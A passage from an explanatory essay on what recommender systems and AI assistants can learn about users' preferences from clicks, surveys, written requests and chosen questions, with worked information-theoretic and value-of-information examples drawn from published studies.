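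The floor does survive many signals in one important case. Let Y be everything the user will ever click and H be her appeal weights. Her clicks then depend on her lasting value only through H, so however long the log grows, it can't contain more information about that value than H does, which is 10.4 bits in the central example. With 83 bits' worth of equally likely possibilities, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 11.4/83, or 86%, for any number of clicks. How much a set of signals can reveal therefore depends on whether their errors are independent, and so average out, or shared by all of them.

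### Tastes that keep changing

Even when each signal's error is independent of the others, more signals can reveal only so much if the user's wants change. An old click reflects what she wanted when she made it, so it becomes less informative about what she wants now, even as new clicks arrive.

We can calculate the limit using the earlier 50-weight logistic model, in which clicks depend directly on the weights the agent is trying to estimate. Suppose the user gives 100 answers a day and each of her weights drifts at random, gaining a variance of 1/T per day. After T days, the variance from this drift equals the original variance between people, so T measures how slowly her tastes change.

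1. Each answer adds 0.207/50 = 0.0041 to the precision of each weight, so a day's answers add 0.41.
2. When the agent's variance is D, adding a small amount r to the precision lowers the variance by about r × D². At the target of D = 0.1, a day's answers lower it by 0.41 × 0.01 = 0.0041.
3. Meanwhile her tastes raise it by 1/T. The agent can hold its position only if 1/T is no more than 0.0041, which means that T must be at least about 240 days.

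If a user's tastes turn over in less than about eight months, the agent can't cut its variance by 90%, however many years she stays. In general, the fraction of variance remaining settles at D = 1/√(0.41 × T), where T is the turnover time in days.

| Time for tastes to turn over | Best lasting cut in variance at 100 answers a day |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 72% |
| 3 months | 84% |
| 8 months | 90% |
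| 2 years | 94% |
| 10 years | 97% |

The same balance holds when measured in bits. Near the target, each answer adds about 0.015 bits, so a day's answers add 1.5 bits. At a turnover time of eight months, a day of drift removes about as much. If her weights also tend to return towards the population average, the agent has slightly less to track, and the threshold falls from about eight months to seven.

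Answering more often eases this limit, unlike the one on appeal. Even if her tastes turn over in three months, the agent could cut the variance by 90% with about 265 answers a day. But doubling the number of answers per day lowers the remaining variance by only 29%. A 99% cut at 100 answers a day would need tastes that take 66 years to turn over, and practically nobody's tastes are that stable.

The calculation assumes that all of a person's preferences change at the same speed. But her interest in a football tournament may last a month and her dislike of horror films a lifetime, so an agent could know some of her weights very well while always being out of date on others.

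### Users who are still learning what they like

In the cases so far, the user knew her own preferences, even when her clicks didn't reflect them. But someone new to a video app can't know how much she would enjoy most of its videos. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, by Yao, Li and colleagues, models a recommender system that tries to find the best of several categories for such a user.

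The agent recommends a category, and the user accepts or rejects it. If she accepts, she finds out how good the item was, but the agent sees only that she accepted. She keeps a range of plausible values for each category, and rejects a recommendation only if some other category's range lies entirely above the range of the recommended one. Her ranges are wide at first, so she accepts almost anything. The agent therefore learns very little from an acceptance, and more from a rejection.

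When the agent sees only whether the user accepts or rejects each item, the number of interactions it needs to find her best category with an error rate of δ grows like 1/δ, and Yao and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. If the agent could see how much she enjoyed each item, the number would grow like log(1/δ). Cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.1% therefore takes 100 times as many interactions when the agent sees only her choices, but about three times as many when it sees her enjoyment. The difference arises because the agent relies on her judgment, and her own error rate falls slowly as she gains experience. With ten categories and one typical setting for how adventurous she is, Yao and colleagues' method first collects 200 acceptances for an error rate of about 10%, and 2,000 for 1%.

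The agent in this case still learns what the user wants, though slowly, but it may never do so if she never becomes a good judge. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* studies an agent that offers two items at a time and sees which one the user picks. Regret is the total utility she loses compared with always getting the best item. Over T choices, the regret of the paper's method grows no faster than about T^(½ + γ), where γ is close to 0 for a user who learns efficiently and rises towards ½ as her learning slows. With γ at 0.1, a hundred times as many choices shrinks the bound on the average loss per choice by a factor of about 6. With γ at 0.4, it shrinks by a factor of only 1.6. With γ at ½, neither her estimates nor the agent's ever converge to the true values.

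Her mistakes also differ from ordinary noise because they depend on what the agent has shown her. Suppose an agent happens to recommend few documentaries in the first month. She doesn't discover that she likes them, so she skips the next one, and the agent takes this as evidence that she isn't interested. It then stops recommending documentaries, so she loses the chance to find out that she likes them. Averaging over more clicks can't remove this error, because the agent's response to those clicks helps maintain it.

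### Recommendations that change the user

An agent may also change what the user prefers. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, represent her opinion on some issue as a number x between −1 and 1. After each recommendation she clicks on, her new opinion is a weighted average of three things: her original opinion x₀ (weight α), her latest opinion (weight β), and the position u of the item (the rest of the weight). If she clicks on everything and the agent keeps recommending the same position, her opinion settles at

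x = ηx₀ + (1 − η)u, where η = α/(1 − β)

Suppose α and β are both 0.3, so that η is 0.43. A user who starts firmly against something (−1), and whose feed is entirely in favour of it (+1), ends up mildly in favour (+0.14). In the same model, if she clicks less and less over time, her opinion returns to where it began. She can also stay within a limit she has chosen by cutting back only when she notices that she has moved too far. These results come from theory and simulations, so they don't show how far real feeds move people's opinions.

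An agent that starts observing the user at the end of this process can infer x from her clicks, but not x₀. An opinion of +0.14 could belong to the user above or to someone who started at −0.14 and holds her views more firmly, with an η of 0.75. More clicks would measure the +0.14 more precisely without showing which of them she is. An agent with records from the beginning could tell, but it would face a different problem. The user now responds more warmly to favourable items than she did at first, which looks like confirmation that the agent was right to recommend them.

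Clicks have no single quantity to measure until someone decides whether the agent should serve the preferences a user arrived with or the ones she has now. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh settle this by assuming that the user counts any distance from her original opinion as a loss, but a user who has been persuaded by good arguments might count it as a gain.

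## Choosing better signals and deciding when to stop asking

An agent that has learned what it can from clicks has to get the rest some other way, usually by asking. Questions take up the user's time and patience, so the agent needs a way to choose between them. One reasonable procedure is:

1. Use behaviour that costs the user nothing, until more of it would barely change what the agent believes about its target.
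2. For each possible question, estimate how many bits about the target the answer would add. Multiply by the chance that she answers, and divide by the seconds the question takes from her on average.
3. Ask the question with the highest result, then recalculate, because one answer can make similar questions redundant.
4. Stop when further answers would improve the agent's decisions by less than they cost her.

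### Bits about the target, per second

Clicks cost the user no extra time, since she makes them anyway. But in the earlier example, where appeal and lasting value had a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited clicks gave only 0.21 bits about the lasting value of any one dimension, such as horror. Suppose the agent asks her whether she is glad, looking back, to have horror films in her feed, and her answer has a correlation of 0.7 with the lasting value. That one answer carries

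½ log₂(1/(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 bits

or more than twice as much as all the clicks she could ever make. Twenty-two such answers, each about a different dimension, carry more than the 10.4 bits that unlimited clicks provide across all 50. At ten seconds each, they would take her less than four minutes. If the agent already has the unlimited clicks, the horror question still adds 0.39 bits, while another click adds nothing.

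The best question to ask depends on what the agent is trying to learn. In an earlier example, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carried 0.61 bits about a user's stable preference but only 0.20 about lasting value. At the measured 3.9 seconds per rating, that is 0.16 bits per second about the preference and 0.05 about lasting value. A question asked a week later that took six seconds and whose answer matched lasting value 90% of the time would carry 0.53 bits about lasting value, or 0.09 per second. It would therefore be a better use of the user's time if the agent is trying to learn about lasting value.

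Users also spend time on questions they ignore. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap questionnaire at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. It appears on about 0.5% of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of the questionnaires they see. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watches 300 videos a day would give at most about 11 answers a year. If ignoring the question takes half a second and answering it takes two, users spend at least 26 seconds in total for each answer collected. An answer worth 0.49 bits would then yield about 0.02 bits per second of users' time, compared with 0.25 if everyone answered.

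### Turning a few answers into predictions for everyone

An agent can't learn much about one person from eleven answers a year, but a platform with millions of users can collect enough answers to learn what their behaviour usually means. Suppose a survey finds that 80% of viewers who replay a video are satisfied with it, compared with 40% of those who watch to the end and then argue in the comments. The platform can apply those rates to views it never asked about. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, YouTube does this by training a model to predict survey responses for everyone.

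Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for short videos. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. A small model then learns to predict positive ratings from the main ranking system's existing predictions, such as the probability of a like, and some new inputs.

| | Earlier rule | Model trained on surveys |
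|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (positive predictions that were right) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (positive answers it predicted) | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Bits about the answer (calculated here) | 0.014 | 0.12 |

The first three rows imply that about 39% of the answers were positive, which lets us calculate the last row. The earlier rule was right for about 48% of the videos it picked, compared with about 39% for random picks. The new model's predictions carry more than eight times as much information as the earlier rule's. The new model has extra inputs, and the earlier rule may have discarded much of what the behaviour revealed.

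In a test on over 10 million users, the model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.84%, while total engagement rose by 5.2%.

Kuaishou asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" and "Uncertain". The main difficulty in training is that clicks and watch times vastly outnumber these answers and would outweigh them. Li and colleagues therefore give the ranking model a questionnaire branch, a small set of extra weights that only the answers can change. The main model can use the branch's output, but the answers can't directly change the main model's weights through this branch. A separate training step, adapted from a method for training language models, moves the main ranking towards the order that the questionnaire branch predicts. Removing the extra weights hurt performance more than removing any other part they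 tested.

The system ran for seven days on 5.1% of the main traffic, in two parts of the app. The results are changes relative to the existing ranking.

| Measure | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded to others | +2.18% | +2.05% |

These gains are small but consistent. Satisfaction and engagement rose together at both companies, which is encouraging for the platforms but is limited evidence of lasting value, because viewers answer both surveys during or just after watching, when a tempting video may still seem worthwhile. Li and colleagues say their question measures the immediate experience, which they distinguish from longer-term interests and values.

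### How calibration goes wrong

A model that predicts answers from behaviour makes the same prediction for users who behave alike. If one viewer is glad about 90% of the cooking videos she finishes and another is glad about 30%, a model trained on equal numbers of both kinds of viewer will predict 60% for each, unless it also uses each viewer's own answers.

The surveyed views may also be unrepresentative. Kuaishou surveys viewers only after they have watched seven seconds or half of the video. This ensures they have seen enough to judge, but it leaves out the videos they abandoned immediately. A model trained on the answers has to extrapolate to those early exits.

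Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, avoid this problem by surveying users of a large social media platform about videos they skipped as well as videos they watched. They also give more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond, defined by age, region, activity and time on the platform. As with thumbs ratings, though, the results will still be biased if satisfied and dissatisfied users in the same group aren't equally willing to answer.

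The survey may also ask the wrong question. Bakhshi and colleagues asked viewers whether the video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Only the answer to the third question helped predict whether a viewer came back the next day, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%. But the first question did improve the ranking when Meta used it in the Reels system, so the best question to ask depends on what the answer will be used for.

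Return visits measure a platform's goal more closely than they measure the user's welfare. In the potato-chip model, a user returns as long as a visit leaves her even slightly better off than staying away, so her return doesn't show whether the visit was worth 13 units to her or 1.

Agreement with behaviour isn't a good test of a survey either, because a survey that merely repeated what the clicks showed would pass. Li and colleagues use this test to support their questionnaire, showing that viewers engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying. Bakhshi and colleagues found that survey answers shared little information with any single engagement signal, which could mean that the answers added something new or that they were noisy. The answers did predict next-day returns, which is better evidence that they weren't just noise.

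Finally, the meaning of behaviour can change once a platform starts to rank by it. If replays usually indicate satisfaction, the ranking will favour videos that people replay, including ones they replay only because they were too fast to follow the first time. Old survey answers won't reveal the change. Li and colleagues keep training their model on new answers, which should help as long as the surveys include some videos the model did not favour.

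### Which questions to ask a new user

When a new user joins a film site, the agent knows nothing about her and has to decide which films to ask about. A film that everyone likes is a poor choice because the agent can predict her rating. A film that divides opinion would reveal more, but only if she has seen it. The expected number of bits is therefore roughly

chance that she can rate the film × entropy of its ratings

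Suppose 60% of new users have seen a hit film whose ratings have an entropy of 1.5 bits, and 2% have seen an obscure film whose ratings have an entropy of 2.2 bits. Asking about the hit provides 0.9 bits on average, about 20 times the 0.044 bits from asking about the obscure film.

Rashid, Albert and colleagues (2002), in *Getting to Know You*, tested several ways of choosing which films to ask MovieLens users to rate. In a pilot study using the films with the highest entropy, two users each had to look through several hundred titles to find ten they could rate. They then ran a live experiment in which new users saw pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten. Of the 351 people who joined during the experiment, 302 finished signing up.

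| How the site chose films | Average pages needed | Accuracy in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 1.9 | close to the best |
| Similar to films she had rated | 2.3 | poor for the number of ratings |
| Popularity combined with entropy | 4.0 | best |
| MovieLens's older method, mostly random | 7.0 | not tested |

The live version of the third method used the logarithm of popularity. Without it, differences in popularity were so large that the method chose almost the same films as popularity alone. The simulation used the version without the logarithm, so its accuracy results may not apply to the live, four-page version. People using the older method had declined to take part in the experiment, so their seven pages are only a rough baseline.

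The second method shows why counting ratings can mislead. In the simulation, it found far more films that users could rate than any other method did, but 57 of those ratings led to predictions about as accurate as those from eight ratings of randomly chosen films. Rashid and colleagues suggest that the method kept selecting similar films. Once someone has rated one Star Trek film highly, her ratings of the others are easy to predict, so they add little.

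Entropy is only an approximate guide to how useful a question is, because it also includes noise. A better score would use the mutual information between the rating and the target, given the user's earlier answers. Still, simply combining an item's popularity with a measure of how mixed people's responses to it were seems to work outside films too. *Addressing the Cold User Problem for Model-Based Recommender Systems* tested several strategies on data from the Dutch department store de Bijenkorf, and the best one used this combination.

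### Making ordinary behaviour more informative

An interface can also get more information from behaviour without asking users questions. Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018), in *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, had people choose a film from a Netflix-style display. In one version, users had to click to see a film's details, and in the other they only had to hover over it. The researchers counted a click for details, or a hover of at least two seconds, as a sign of interest.

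When the display initially showed only posters, the average number of these signs per session rose from 3.34 with clicking to 4.93 with hovering, an increase of 48%. When it also showed each film's year, genre and rating, the number rose from 3.59 to 4.89, or 36%. (The study gives the increases as 32% and 27%, apparently because it divides by the higher number.) Each sign was about as closely related to how much people wanted to watch the film with hovering as with clicking. People preferred hovering and took no longer to choose.

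Showing only posters also produced more hovers, but most of the extra hovers were short, and users preferred having the details. Hiding information to make people investigate is therefore a poor way to collect data. A better option may be a shortlist where users can keep films they are considering. Schnabel and colleagues report that, in earlier work, shortlists doubled the feedback in sessions that had them and made users more satisfied.

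These changes help the agent learn about immediate appeal faster, but they don't increase how much appeal can reveal about lasting value. To learn more about lasting value, an interface has to record choices that depend on something other than appeal. A music app could replace its skip button with three buttons, for "not for me", "not now" and "heard it too often". If the three reasons are equally common, knowing which one applies adds as much as 1.6 bits of information to each skip.

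Before a session starts, a video app could ask the user how many videos she wants to watch. In the earlier comparison of two feeds with identical session lengths, the user wants 8 items on average from the first feed and 4 from the second. If she can predict this even roughly, a few answers would show which feed keeps her longer than she wants.

### Combining a message with a menu

AI shopping assistants let a user describe what she wants and then choose from several suggestions. Both steps take effort. Dong and colleagues, whose estimate of 15 dimensions was mentioned earlier, model how to divide the effort between them.

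The user's ideal product is a direction in a d-dimensional space, and so is every product on sale. A product's utility to her is its alignment with the ideal, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 on average for a product chosen at random. She sends a noisy message about her ideal, the agent replies with a menu of n products, and she picks the best one. Her payoff is

utility of her choice − λ_c × (information in the message) − λ_s × log n

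where λ_c and λ_s are the costs of communicating and searching. The cost of the message depends on how much the agent learns about her preferences, not on the number of words.

Let ρ be the typical alignment between her message and her true ideal. When d is large, the message must carry about

((d − 2)/2) × log₂(1/(1 − ρ²)) bits

For an alignment of 0.7, this is about 6 bits with 15 dimensions, 23 bits with 50 and 242 bits with 500. A useful message needs more bits as d grows because the product could be wrong in each dimension separately. A shopper who specifies only a jacket's colour has said a lot if jackets differ in two ways, but very little if they differ in fifty.

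A menu can do the same job, but its size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions she leaves unspecified, because it has to cover their combinations. Without any message, by the model's approximation for large d, she would need about 160 random products to find one with an alignment of 0.7 in 15 dimensions, and about 20 million in 50.

When it is best to combine a message with a menu depends on how the agent chooses the menu. Dong and colleagues first consider an agent that draws products at random from its posterior, as a language model might do by default. With a message alignment of 0.7, a single product drawn this way has an average utility of only 0.7² = 0.49, because the random draw adds its own error to the error in the message. A menu gives the user a chance to correct both errors. If communicating takes little enough effort compared with searching, the user does best to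 send a partial message and browse several suggestions. Above a certain level of effort, she does best to send no message and just browse.

A more carefully designed agent can keep its suggestions closer to the message. If it suggests only one product, it should suggest exactly the one the message describes, which has an average utility of 0.7 instead of 0.49. When the agent makes this adjustment optimally and d is large, combining the two methods no longer has any benefit, and the user should rely entirely on whichever costs less per unit of information.

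Combining them may still make sense if some features are harder to describe than others. In an extension of the model, the user describes the features that are easy to put into words and searches for the rest. Someone buying a coat could state her size and budget, then look at pictures to choose the style. At the other extreme, Dong and colleagues cite a long research report, where reading several versions would take so much effort that writing one careful request is worthwhile.

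For 15 dimensions and what they consider plausible costs, they report that the best menu has 15 products, but their formula, n = e^(αd), gives about 9 with their α of 0.15. A menu of 15 would need an α of about 0.18. Either size is realistic for a shopping page. But with 50 dimensions, the same α of 0.15 would give a menu of about 1,800, so the example doesn't show that short menus work for more complicated preferences.

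The model probably makes large menus look too attractive, because going from 10 products to 100 adds no more reading effort than going from 1 to 10. If effort instead grows in proportion to the menu's length, messages become more worthwhile. The model also assumes that the user knows her ideal and always recognizes the best product on the menu. In practice, she may pick the most appealing one and regret it later.

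### What a sentence adds to clicks

A user who types "Please stop showing me videos about dieting" may have clicked on every such video, in which case her clicks would suggest the opposite. A written request can also cover things the feed has never shown her, whereas a click can only respond to what is on the screen. The request can give a reason or set a condition, such as no violent films while her children are awake.

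Her sentence has 43 characters, which a computer would typically store in 344 bits. Most of those bits have nothing to do with her preferences, because she could have written "no more diet videos" and meant the same thing. If one user in 16 wants to avoid these videos, learning that she is one of them provides log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. This is still a lot for perhaps 15 seconds of typing, but it is about 1% of the message's length.

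The agent may not get the full 4 bits, because it has to work out whether "dieting" includes healthy recipes and whether the request applies next year. It also can't count on such a message from every user, since people tend to write only when something bothers them. Asking a short follow-up question about recipes may be more useful than asking her to write another sentence.

### When to stop asking

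The number of bits that remain unknown is a poor guide to when the agent should stop, because some of them may not affect any decision. Decision theory measures the value of information as

value of asking = expected utility of the best choice after the answer − expected utility of the best choice now

The agent should ask if this is greater than what answering costs the user.

Suppose an assistant is choosing between two restaurants for her. The seafood restaurant is worth 8 units to her on average if she eats shellfish and 0 if she doesn't, and the Italian one is worth 5 either way. The assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that she eats shellfish. It is also unsure about 30 other yes/no facts, such as whether she likes loud music, and gives each even odds. Together, these facts could raise or lower the seafood restaurant's value by at most 2 units.

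If the assistant asks nothing, it books the seafood restaurant, and the expected utility is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If it first asks about shellfish, the expected utility rises to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7. That question adds 0.5 units of utility, although its answer carries only 0.47 bits. The other 30 facts carry 30 bits but are worth nothing for this decision, because the seafood restaurant is worth at least 6 if she eats shellfish and at most 2 if she doesn't, and no combination of those facts could change the choice. The assistant should therefore ask only about shellfish.

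The calculation should include later decisions that the answer would improve. If asking about shellfish put a burden of 0.6 units on her, it wouldn't be worthwhile for one dinner, but it would be for two similar ones.

Judging questions one at a time can make the agent stop too early. Suppose there is an 80% chance that option A is better for the user than option B, the better option is worth 1 unit more, and each of her answers is right 75% of the time, with independent errors. One answer in favour of B raises the chance that B is better to only 43%, so the agent would choose A whatever she said, and asking a single question has no value. Two answers in favour of B raise the chance to 69%, so the agent would switch to B. Asking both questions is therefore worth about 0.06 units. The agent should consider short series of questions before it decides that none is worth asking.

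In the model by Dong and colleagues, adding detail to a message has diminishing returns. If the agent draws a single suggestion from its posterior and d is large, a message with b bits per dimension gives an expected utility of about 1 − 4^(−b). The first bit per dimension adds 0.75, the second 0.19 and the third 0.05. The user should stop adding detail when the effort of the next bit would outweigh its benefit. If the effort per bit per dimension exceeds about 1.39 units of utility from the start, she does best to say nothing.

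All of these calculations use the agent's own probabilities. If it is wrongly certain that she eats shellfish, the value of asking will come out as zero. Before an agent stops, its developers should therefore look for signs of false confidence:

- Compare its predictions with survey answers that it hasn't trained on. When it gives an 80% chance that she will be glad, she should be glad about 80% of the time. Accuracy in predicting clicks isn't a substitute.
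- Ask about some items that it ranked low or that she skipped. Otherwise it may never find out which good items it is hiding from her.
- Widen the prior and recalculate. If its choices change a lot, it is relying mainly on what other people like.
- Check unusual users and less common kinds of request separately, because good average results can conceal large errors for both.
- Repeat a few questions after some time. If her answers change, the agent has either overestimated how reliable they are or missed a change in what she wants.
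- Look for a different kind of user who would have left the same log. If there is one and she would need different decisions, a longer log of the same kind doesn't justify more confidence.
- Keep asking a small number of randomly timed questions after the agent has stopped its regular ones, so that it can notice when it should start again.
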